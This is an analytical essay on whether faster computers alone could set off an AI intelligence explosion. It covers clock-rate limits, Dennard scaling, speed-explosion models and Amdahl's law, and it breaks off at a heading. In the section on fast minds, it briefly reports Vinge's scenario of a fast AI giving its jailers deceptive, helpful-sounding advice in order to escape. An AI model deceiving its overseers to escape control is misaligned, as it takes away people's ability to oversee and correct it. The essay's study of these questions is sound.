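# Can faster computers alone make AI explode in ability? Physical limits, 3D chips and optical computing

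## What does it mean for a computer to be faster?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI improves AI, rapidly increasing its ability. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could also be better at designing machines. In one version of the argument, speed alone is enough, because faster computers run AI researchers faster, and those researchers then build even faster computers. Whether that loop could start depends a good deal on what "faster" means. Engineers use the word when a computer produces a single answer sooner, when it produces more answers per second and sometimes, loosely, when it produces more answers per unit of electricity. Since about 2005, these three measures have improved at very different rates.

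### One answer or a thousand

Suppose that one processor needs 20 seconds to run an AI model through a long chain of reasoning, and draws 500 watts while it runs. With 1,000 of these processors, a thousand people can each ask a question at the same time and get an answer 20 seconds later. Total output rises from one answer every 20 seconds to 50 answers a second. But somebody with only one question still waits 20 seconds, because each step of the reasoning starts from the result of the previous one. Each answer also still takes 10,000 joules (500 watts for 20 seconds).

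Serial speed is how quickly a computer completes one chain of dependent steps, and the 999 extra processors did not increase it. They increased throughput, the total work done per second across everything running in parallel, by a factor of a thousand. Energy per operation stayed the same, so the electricity bill also grew a thousandfold.

The example slightly oversimplifies. Several processors can often share a single question, because some of the work within each step, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, splits into independent parts. But the answer still takes at least as long as the longest chain of steps that depend on each other, and the processors must also send each other messages, which take time.

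Latency is the delay between asking for a result or a piece of data and getting it. Spending more money increases throughput much more readily than it reduces latency. A signal cannot reach a computer 300 metres away in less than a microsecond, however many cables run in parallel. Over the two decades to 2004, each time the bandwidth of processors, memories, networks and disks (the data they could move per second) doubled, their latency improved by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4.

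### Transistors, clock cycles and FLOPs

A transistor is an electrical switch. The voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A few transistors wired together form a logic gate, a circuit that computes something simple, such as "output 1 if both inputs are 1". Nearly all digital chips today use CMOS, a technology that pairs two complementary kinds of transistor so that a gate draws much power only while its output changes.

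Signals take time to pass through a row of gates, so a processor needs a clock to synchronize its circuits. At each tick, circuits store the results of one small step and start the next. The time between ticks is the clock cycle. At 3 gigahertz (GHz), or three billion ticks a second, a cycle lasts a third of a nanosecond, in which light travels about 10 centimetres.

Designers shortened the cycle by making each gate switch sooner and by putting fewer gates in a row between ticks. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by a committee of American computer scientists and engineers, measures the cycle in units of one standard gate's delay. The cycle fell from 60–90 of these units at the end of the 1980s to 12–25 in 2003–2004. After that, designers could remove few more gates, because a cycle has to contain some useful logic.

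The usual unit of work for AI is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (an addition or a multiplication) on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures throughput, and FLOP/J, operations per joule, measures energy efficiency. A watt is one joule per second, so "FLOP/s per watt" and FLOP/J are the same. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip at the time, at up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J, or about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation.

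Any such figure should come with a precision, which is the number of bits (0s and 1s) used to represent each number. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. Shorter numbers take up less memory and less time to move. The circuit that multiplies them shrinks roughly with the square of their length, so halving the bits cuts the circuit to about a quarter of its size. Coarser rounding does less harm in neural networks than in most software, because each output sums thousands of products and the rounding errors partly cancel. Designers make even four bits workable by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. AI developers have therefore moved towards lower precision, as Epoch AI notes in its hardware database. A chip that doubles its FLOP/s by halving its precision does not perform any particular operation faster.

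### Waiting for memory

FLOP/s figures are also peak rates. They measure how fast the arithmetic units could work if the next numbers were always at hand, but the numbers are usually in separate memory chips, called DRAM, because the memory on the processor itself is small.

Language models are an extreme case. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read nearly all of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes. NVIDIA's A100 chip of 2020 has a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second, so reading the weights takes 8 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about two FLOPs per weight, would take 0.05 milliseconds at the chip's peak of 312 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. When the chip serves one user, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

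*MLSYSIM* (2026), a mathematical model of AI hardware, reaches a similar result for an AI model of this size on a single GPU. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units, originally designed for images and now the standard AI processor.) Raising memory bandwidth by 10% cut the delay per token by 8.8%, while raising peak FLOP/s by 10% had no effect. This calculation assumes the chip serves one user at a time. When a chip serves many users together, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them, so the arithmetic units have more to do and throughput rises, but each user's text doesn't arrive any sooner.

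The mismatch has grown. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit FLOP/s of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Moving data farther takes more energy as well as more time. Fetching data from DRAM takes about 100 times the energy of fetching it from memory on the chip, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) write in *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year roadmap for AI hardware, that computers now use more energy moving data than computing on it.

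### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law, the best-known trend in computing, describes how many transistors a chip holds and what they cost. It doesn't directly describe any of the quantities above. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) looked at how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to minimize the cost of each component. The number was then about 50 and had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975, Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years (Computer History Museum, *1965*). Moore discussed heat only briefly in the 1965 paper, remarking that smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit area.

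Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, turned that remark into design rules. The designer shrinks every dimension of the transistor by a factor κ, including the thickness of its insulating layer, lowers the voltage by the same factor, and raises the concentration of the impurities that make the silicon conduct. The electric field inside the device then stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like a scaled copy of the large one. The team built devices for κ = 5 and found that the measured currents and switching voltages scaled as predicted.

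The payoff follows from a formula for the power that a circuit uses in switching:

P ≈ C × V² × f

Here C is capacitance (how much charge the circuit must move for each volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock rate. Charging and discharging a wire takes about C × V² of energy, and the circuit does this up to f times a second. Under Dennard scaling, C falls by a factor of κ, V² falls by κ² and f rises by κ, so each circuit uses 1/κ² of its former power. Its area also shrinks to 1/κ² of what it was, so the power per square millimetre stays the same.

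κ was about 1.4 in a typical generation, so a new chip of the same size had twice as many transistors, ran at a 40% higher clock speed and gave off no more heat. Each switching event used a little over a third as much energy as before. While this lasted, serial speed, throughput and energy per operation all improved together, so there was little need to specify which kind of "faster" one meant. According to the National Research Council, single-processor performance grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years, as the shorter cycles described above and other design improvements added to the gains from shrinking transistors.

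### Why clock rates stalled

The recipe failed because manufacturers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and the supply voltage has to be well above it for the transistor to switch quickly, so lowering the supply means lowering the threshold too. But even below its threshold, a transistor leaks some current, because heat always gives a few electrons enough energy to get over the barrier. This leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. It hardly mattered when thresholds were around 800 millivolts, but halving that multiplies it by 10,000. Dennard and colleagues had pointed out in 1974 that this behaviour does not scale. By the early 2000s leakage had become a noticeable share of total chip power, and manufacturers nearly stopped lowering voltages.

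The formula gives the consequences for one generation of shrinking with κ = 1.4:

| Change per generation | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance (C) | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared (V²) | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock rate (f) | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per circuit | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Circuits per unit area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
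| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

With the voltage fixed, three more generations of rising clock rates would have produced eight times the heat from the same area. Chips could not have handled this, because designers had been raising clock rates faster than Dennard's scaling rules allowed and chips were already near the limit of air cooling, which the Council puts at about 130 watts. Even holding the clock rate constant does not fully solve the problem, as the last column shows.

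*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) reports that Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because its power density required awkward cooling. Clock rates have risen slowly since then. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) compares 3 GHz in 2008 with a ceiling of 5–6 GHz in 2022, at most a doubling in fourteen years.

Manufacturers put the extra transistors into more processors per chip instead, and the same formula explains why. Two processors running at half the clock rate can match the throughput of one at the full rate if the work divides evenly, although any single chain of steps takes twice as long. Slower circuits can work at a lower voltage, say 80% of the original, so the two processors together use 2 × 0.8² × 0.5 = 0.64 times the original power.

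Speeding up a single processor takes more energy per instruction. After adjusting for improvements in manufacturing, Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as the much older i486 but used 23 times the power, so each instruction took roughly 4 times the energy. The National Research Council concluded in 2011 that sequential computing "must give way" to parallelism.

### Where AI's speed has come from since

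AI was well placed for this change, because neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, and a matrix multiplication consists of a great many small products that a chip can compute side by side. William Dally, chief scientist of NVIDIA, put the performance gain of the company's GPUs at 5,000-fold over 12 years in a June 2026 lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). Slides from the National Academies divide up a gain of the same size, measured on single chips running trained models:

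- about 32-fold from number formats, going from 32 bits down to 4
- about 12.5-fold from complex instructions
- about 3-fold from better manufacturing processes
- 2-fold from sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero)
- 2-fold from a larger area of silicon

The complex instructions run on specialised matrix hardware. An ordinary instruction performs one multiplication, and fetching and decoding it can use more energy than the multiplication itself. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices spreads that overhead across dozens or hundreds of multiplications. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* attributes the same factor of 12.5 to such instructions in an earlier tally, where the total gain was 1,000-fold in ten years.

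The 5,000 figure is a manufacturer's peak, and it counts a 4-bit operation at the end of the period as equal to a 32-bit operation at the start. Epoch AI finds that performance at a constant 16 bits grew 36% a year across AI chips, which compounds to about 40-fold over 12 years. Adding matrix units while dropping from 32 to 16 bits gave roughly another factor of 10, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). Clock speed contributed very little, rising less than threefold from about 0.7 GHz in NVIDIA's 2012 chip to about 2 GHz in its recent data-centre chips.

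The rest came from buying more chips. Dally estimated that demand for AI computing had grown 10 million times. The gain per chip leaves a factor of about 2,000, which developers have met by running thousands of GPUs together. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* found that the computation used to train notable models doubled every five to six months after 2010. The performance of a single chip at constant precision took 2.3 years to double, so most of that growth must have come from more chips, longer training runs and the changes in hardware and number formats described above.

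Most of the progress of the past two decades has therefore been in throughput and energy efficiency, while the argument for a speed-driven explosion depends heavily on serial speed. Can faster computers alone set off an intelligence explosion, and how much does extra speed help a research team that also has to wait for experiments and factories? How far is today's hardware from its practical limits, and from the limits set by physics? How much of the remaining gap could engineers close by stacking chips in three dimensions, or by using light to move data and perhaps to compute?

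## Could faster computers alone set off an intelligence explosion?

The original argument for an intelligence explosion, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, sometimes dated 1965), was about ability more than speed. Good mentioned speed as something computers already had. In a remark quoted on organism.earth, he gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and people the advantage in imagination. Later writers developed a version of the argument in which speed alone causes the explosion.

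### How speed entered the argument

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff came close to that version by asking what would happen once AI systems did computer science. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. By the first equation, the community grows faster when developers spend more or when each dollar buys more computing. By the second, the percentage growth of x is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose A = 0.173, so that a community of the original size would double x every four years. The two equations combine into one:

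dc/dt = A × (c² − 1)/2 + R

Something that grows in proportion to its own square reaches infinity in a finite time, unlike something that grows exponentially. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.6 years if each year's spending were enough, at starting prices, to add machines equal to the whole original community (R = 1). It would take 11.1 years for R = 0.1 and 21.5 years for R = 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold would lengthen the wait less than fivefold.

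Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. Infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, and the doubtful assumption here was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. His more modest estimate was growth of at least 100-fold in 11 years. Solomonoff's machines get cheaper and therefore more numerous, which raises the community's throughput without making any single machine think faster.

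In November 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning about the dangers of AI, announced a web essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, in which rising computing speed drives the intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, 1996). The essay assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work. Once AI systems running on those computers do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The systems then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years of work in one calendar year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and the total never exceeds four years. "Singularity" here has its mathematical meaning, a point at which some quantity becomes infinite.

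The philosopher David Chalmers gave this loop its name. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called it the speed explosion and separated it from Good's intelligence explosion, since either could in principle happen without the other. Chalmers also stipulated that a machine which merely thinks faster is not more intelligent. On those definitions, a pure speed explosion would end with researchers exactly as clever as they were at the start, thinking enormously fast. (Whether enough speed can make up for missing ability is a separate matter.)

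Chalmers thought that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion would work particularly well together. Suppose that two years of work produce a machine that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that each later generation takes half as long as the one before. After ten generations, the machines think 1,024 times as fast but are only 2.6 times as intelligent. The whole infinite series of generations takes four years, and the first ten use all but the last day and a half, so every later generation has to fit into that time.

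### What the series needs

If the first doubling takes 18 months instead of two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the intervals have a finite sum: 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months. But the eleventh doubling would take under 13 hours and the twenty-first would take 45 seconds, and within each interval somebody would have to design the new chips, manufacture them and move the researchers onto them.

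Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of each interval. Suppose that 6 of the 18 months are physical delay, such as making and testing chips. The other 12 months halve with each doubling of speed, so the intervals run 18, 12, 9, 7.5 and so on, approaching 6 months. Speed then doubles about every 6 months, three times as often as at first. This is still ordinary exponential growth, so speed never becomes infinite.

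AI researchers could also shorten the delay, for example by designing better factory equipment. If each doubling cut the delay by a tenth, all the delays together would add up to 60 months, and growth would again reach infinity in about seven years. But this requires the delay to keep shrinking towards zero. If the delay has any minimum, even a few days, growth becomes exponential again, though very steep.

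The delay model also assumes that researchers finish building one doubling before they start on the next. Researchers thinking 1,000 times as fast as people would have 500 subjective years during each six-month wait, and could perhaps design a chip several doublings ahead. Speed would then grow faster than one doubling every six months. It still couldn't become infinite in a finite time, since each jump would be finite and would take another six months. How far ahead they could design depends on how much of chip research needs measurements from real devices.

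In the 2012 paper *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter asked who would notice a speed explosion. If a computer simulates minds and the world they live in, and speeds both up together, every clock in that world speeds up too. The minds can't detect the change unless they look at the external world, which appears to slow down. Outsiders see the simulated society speed up.

In the pure version of the series, the researchers would never experience an explosion, because every doubling would take 18 months of their own time. With a fixed six-month factory delay, the first four doublings would take 18, 24, 36 and 60 months of their time, and the eleventh would take over 500 years. They would see hardware progress slow towards a halt, even as people outside saw computers improving faster than ever.

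### Does each doubling get harder?

The series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Suppose instead that each takes g times as much as the last. The researchers work twice as fast but have g times as much to do, so each interval is g/2 times as long as the previous one. The intervals shrink, and their sum is finite, only if g is below 2. If g is exactly 2, the doubling time stays at 18 months. If g is above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the researchers keep speeding up.

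Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) collected the data needed to estimate g for Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They divided the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014, this number rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years.

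Those 43 years contain about 21.5 doublings. Since each took the same time, the effort behind a doubling also rose 18-fold, so g^21.5 = 18 and g is about 1.14. Bloom and colleagues express this as an exponent, β = 0.2, which means the effort needed for a given percentage gain grows as the 0.2 power of the transistor count. This gives g = 2^0.2, or about 1.15.

If g had been 2, the number of researchers would have had to rise about three-million-fold over the period instead of 18-fold. The estimate of g changes little with the choice of firms. The narrowest industry-wide measure, which counts each firm's research only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, gives an 8-fold rise and a g of 1.10. Counting only Intel and AMD gives a 352-fold rise and a g of 1.31, but part of that rise is Intel's growth from a start-up that did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

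The table shows how each assumption changes the series:

| Assumption | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers never speed up | 18, 18, 18, 18 | 15 years | Doubles every 18 months |
| Faster thinking shortens everything | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | 3 years | Infinite at 36 months |
| 6 months of fixed delay | 18, 12, 9, 7.5 | 7 years | Doubles every 6 months |
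| g = 1.15, no delay | 18, 10.4, 6.0, 3.4 | 3.5 years | Infinite at 42 months |
| g = 1.15 and 6 months of delay | 18, 12.9, 10.0, 8.3 | 7.3 years | Doubles every 6 months |
| g = 2.5, no delay | 18, 22.5, 28.1, 35.2 | 50 years | Keeps slowing down |

A g of 1.15 postpones the infinity by only six months, which is surprising because the paper it comes from argues that ideas are getting harder to find. A fixed delay matters far more. Solomonoff's equations lead to the same threshold. The second equation assumes that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth, the hypothesis that Bloom and colleagues rejected. But even with their diminishing returns added, the solution still reaches infinity on a definite date as long as β is below 1, which is the same condition as g below 2.

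Chips are an unusually favourable case. For productivity across the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4, which means each doubling of productivity would need more than ten times the effort of the last. If the loop also had to improve many other industries, say to get better materials or cheaper electricity, its returns might diminish much faster than the record of Moore's law suggests.

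### Transistors, tools and serial speed

A more basic problem with using 1.15 is that a loop that depends on serial speed can't simply take its g from Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues counted transistors, and since about 2005 extra transistors have mostly raised throughput. Clock rates at most doubled between 2008 and 2022, whereas single-processor performance had earlier doubled in under two years. Even with a constant number of researchers, the clock-rate doubling would have taken about eight times the effort of an earlier doubling. This estimate is crude, partly because manufacturers had stopped trying so hard to raise clock rates, but it is far above 2.

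More transistors would still let developers run more AI researchers in parallel, as in Solomonoff's version, but parallel researchers duplicate some of each other's work. As a robustness check, Bloom and colleagues considered the case where doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output of ideas by only 2^0.75, or about 1.7. Applying this assumption to both the historical record and the series leaves the threshold at g = 2 but lengthens the total from 42 months to about 53.

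Yudkowsky posted a short form of the argument to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technology enthusiasts. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that computer power doubles every two *subjective* years. William Kitchen (1996), another member of the list, thought the first objection didn't apply, because the scenario begins with AI that has already reached human level. But he agreed with the second, because computers were already helping to design computers, with circuit simulators, automatic wiring tools and programs that check designs for errors, and the number of designers had grown. The historical doubling time therefore came from a design effort that was itself speeding up. Kitchen expected AI to produce a shorter but constant doubling time.

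Bloom and colleagues' figures account for the growing number of designers, but not fully for the growing power of their tools, because a dollar bought far more computing in 2014 than in 1971. If tools had contributed to research in proportion to their computing power, the effort behind each doubling would have grown roughly as fast as the chips improved. In that case, g would be about 2 and there would be no acceleration.

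A later thought experiment by Yudkowsky counts against this possibility. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, part of a 2008 debate with Hanson, imagines Intel's engineers having to work with computers from 1998. Yudkowsky, who admitted to having no inside knowledge of Intel, didn't expect progress to fall back to anything like its 1998 level, or to run ten times as fast if the engineers got computers from 2018. Both guesses seem right, since the engineers' own thinking would set much of the pace. They suggest that people were the scarcer input and that g was well below 2, but nobody has run the experiment.

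By then Yudkowsky had long since dropped the series as a forecast. Yudkowsky (1998) replied to Hanson that "Recursive Moore's Law" did not describe a plausible situation, and that nothing justified extending the doublings for ever or assuming that AI researchers would have the same abilities as human ones. Yudkowsky kept the argument as a lower bound, reasoning that positive feedback would speed up progress even if AI never became cleverer than people, but expected other technologies and gains in intelligence to matter more. The 1996 essay had predicted a singularity by 2021, but Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky has since marked it obsolete and no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends. In Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the key issue is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more ability an AI gains when it uses its existing ability to improve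 itself.

### Getting to the same place sooner

Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, objects that no such loop can go on for long. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010) describes his view that improvement will be steady and limited by time, experience and finite resources. He has also argued that because computers can only get so big and fast, a self-improving machine would end up in the same place as ordinary progress, only a bit sooner.

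This objection is correct that physics rules out endless doublings, and Chalmers concedes as much, but how much that matters depends on how many doublings are left. If physics allows 20 more, ordinary progress at 18 months per doubling would take 30 years to reach the limit, a loop with six months of fixed delay per doubling would take 12, and the pure series, with no fixed delay, would take 3. In each case, computers would end up about a million times as fast, and an AI researcher would get through a year of thinking in about 30 seconds. That would transform the world even though the speedup is finite, and reaching it in 3 years instead of 30 would leave people much less time to prepare. If only three doublings are left, the researchers would end up eight times as fast, and Hawkins's description would be about right.

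Chalmers thinks human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits. That seems a safe judgement, but it leaves open how far computers can improve on today's chips, and how much of that improvement could be in serial speed.

### Where speed fits among the feedback loops

More recent work treats hardware as one of several loops. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish between AI that improves software, AI that improves chip technology, and AI and robots that produce more chips. Each loop has a built-in delay:

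| Feedback loop | What improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained model | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | The quality of each chip | Many months to bring the technology into factories and build up a stock of chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

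The probabilities are Davidson and colleagues' own judgements and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. In their terms, a loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, which is equivalent to g being below 2. For chips, they report that each doubling of research has historically produced about five doublings of FLOP/s per dollar. That corresponds to a g of 2^(1/5), or 1.15, in agreement with Bloom and colleagues. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer than five doublings in future, because faster thinking increases only the cognitive part of research and because chips are getting closer to their limits. For software, their central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research, or a g of about 1.8, but the range includes values above and below 2.

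The speed explosion is a special case of the chip technology loop. Davidson and colleagues count every benefit of better chips, including larger training runs and more AI researchers working in parallel, while Yudkowsky's series counts only the faster thinking of each researcher. The chip technology loop is more plausible than the speed argument because it can run on throughput, which has kept growing, without higher clock rates.

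Chip production would still limit how fast the loop could run. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate from the growth of NVIDIA's AI chip revenue that making as many chips as already exist would take about 12 months. If every doubling had to wait for that production, the loop would settle at one doubling a year. That would be a bit more than twice the recent pace, since the performance of a single AI chip at constant precision has been doubling every 2.3 years. The wait could be shorter if developers gave the first new chips to the AI researchers, or if AI found ways to speed up manufacturing. Davidson and colleagues set no threshold for how fast an intelligence explosion has to be, and allow that a large initial jump in the pace of progress could count as one even if progress didn't accelerate further.

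Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to automate software research before chip research. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI developers can observe their own staff doing it. Chip research needs physical experiments and relies on specialised knowledge that engineers pass on to one another, mostly at companies that don't develop AI. The software loop would therefore probably have been running for some time before faster chips began to speed up chip research. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, if the software loop were strong enough to cause an explosion by itself, hardware constraints would not affect how quickly AI became extremely powerful. Better chips matter most if software progress slows down first. Adding the chip technology loop raises Davidson and colleagues' estimate of the chance of accelerating progress from about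 50% to about 75%.

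## How much is extra speed worth to a mind or a research team?

The 36-month series works only if researchers who think twice as fast also make discoveries twice as fast. Some critics doubt that speed adds much to a mind's ability. Others accept that a fast mind would be useful but expect it to spend most of its time waiting for experiments.

### Fast dogs

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He used the question to separate "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind run faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in some way that speed can't provide. Vinge still thought the weak kind formidable because, he argued, a prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly would have years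 to devise helpful-sounding advice that led to an escape.

Walsh (2016) later used the dog to argue against the singularity in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Walsh accepts that faster computers have helped AI learn more quickly and from bigger data sets, but argues that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh adds that people also need years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not be able to shorten.

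This seems right about dogs. A dog probably can't grasp what a rule of chess is, so extra speed would help it very little. Speed can help much more when a mind can already do a task badly. A weak player who knows the rules, and has a year for each move and enough paper to keep track of the variations, would play far better than the same person with one minute. Anders Sandberg notes in aleph.se's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) that better hardware has also brought large improvements in computer chess. Walsh's point about experience is stronger, but faster computers also shorten training for an AI that learns from text and simulations, though they don't speed up experience of the physical world.

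Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, disputes even the premise, suggesting that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess. His evidence is thin. He cites animals that learned some sign language and people who have near-normal abilities despite missing much of their brain, but those people still had human brains. His stronger point is that most intelligence tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher. Some abilities do depend largely on finishing in time. For example, an Intel 286 processor from the 1980s is too slow to recognise live speech, and speeding it up would fix that.

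In *Genius dogs*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) describes how a group of dogs could perform like a human genius. Any person with enough paper, time and patience can follow the steps of any computer program, and twenty poodles should be able to do the same. A trainer would teach them to respond to coloured lights by pressing with a paw, then upload their brains to a gigantic computer, where the dogs would run along a virtual tape and carry out simple instructions. Whatever most of the dogs did would count as the output, which would correct the mistakes of any dog that got bored. If the instructions on the tape described the brain of a human genius, the group as a whole would perform like one.

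All the insight here comes from the program, and the dogs supply only computing power, very inefficiently. If a dog took ten seconds per instruction, and the program needed 10¹⁵ instructions for each second of human thought, the dogs would have to run 10¹⁶ times faster than real ones to keep up with a person. So speed can substitute for ability when somebody has already written down a method that works, which a dog thinking on its own doesn't have.

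The speed explosion begins with AI that can already do research, so the comparison with the dog doesn't apply. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) similarly replies that the possibility of emulating a human brain on a computer undermines Walsh's argument. A sped-up emulation would start with the human abilities that the dog lacks.

### One fast mind or many slow ones

Bostrom later used the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces his examples. A brain emulation running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would experience a year in about 30 seconds and could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

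To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a teacup's fall from a table, which takes about 0.4 seconds, would seem to last a little over an hour. In four hours, the mind could do about four and a half years of thinking, enough for a thesis that requires only thinking and reading. For a thesis on ageing in mice, it would have to wait as long as any other student for the mice to age.

Thinking faster has an advantage over adding more people. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares one person who thinks ten times as fast with ten people at normal speed, each searching the internet for the same fact. The fast person finds it in a tenth of the usual time, while the ten people, searching in parallel, finish only slightly sooner than one of them would alone. In general, a fast mind can do a group's work by taking each member's part in turn. The group's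 main advantage is that its members know different things and approach problems differently, although a fast mind could also try several approaches one after another.

Sandberg and Carl Shulman applied this to AI research in a 2010 talk. By their figures, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI hadn't improved as radically. They suggested that serial bottlenecks limited progress. New algorithms depend on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to finish before they know what to try next. According to aleph.se, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten, although both groups put in 10,000 years of work. If that's right, making each researcher ten times as fast is worth considerably more than hiring ten times as many, provided the experiments speed up too.

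Shulman and Sandberg also asked how much hardware would be available when human-level AI arrived. If computing power is the main obstacle, the first such AI will need nearly all the hardware its developers can afford, and an intelligence explosion could at first go no faster than hardware improves. If software is the main obstacle, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once they find them, they will have enough spare hardware to immediately run the AI very fast or in many copies. This surplus, called a hardware overhang, would make the explosion sudden. Most of the benefit would come from extra copies, though, because additional chips raise throughput far more than serial speed.

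### Waiting for the slow part

The writer Kevin Kelly objected that faster thinking can't speed up progress very much, because progress would soon be held up by slower processes, as *Superintelligence 6*, another part of the reading group, summarises it. Computer engineers have a formula for this, named after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that a program's unavoidably serial parts limit what parallel processors can gain. If a share p of the total time can be made s times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

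speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose that a research team spends 90% of its time thinking and 10% waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or 9.9. Even infinitely fast thinking would give only a factor of 10. The table shows how quickly the waiting takes over:

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
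|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

At the top of the table, almost everything beyond the first factor of 10 is wasted.

Amdahl's law assumes that the team keeps working in the same way, which it probably wouldn't. If thinking became 1,000 times faster, a project with 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for experiments would take 10.1 days, and the team would spend 99% of that time waiting. Since thinking would take so little time, the team should do more of it to plan better experiments and skip unnecessary ones. If 20 times as much thinking made three-quarters of the experiments unnecessary, the project would take 1.8 days of thinking and 2.5 days of waiting. The speed-up would then be 23-fold instead of 9.9-fold. How far this can go depends on the field, because some questions can only be answered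 by experiment or observation.

The benefit also depends on which part of the work the new hardware speeds up. In AI research, most experiments are computations. If every chip completed chains of dependent steps 1,000 times faster, the AIs doing the research would think faster and a month-long training run would finish in about 43 minutes. Research on chips would benefit less, because somebody has to manufacture the devices and measure them. If the hardware gains come as throughput instead of serial speed, a team can run more experiments at once but may still wait nearly as long for each result.

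### Can thinking replace experiments?

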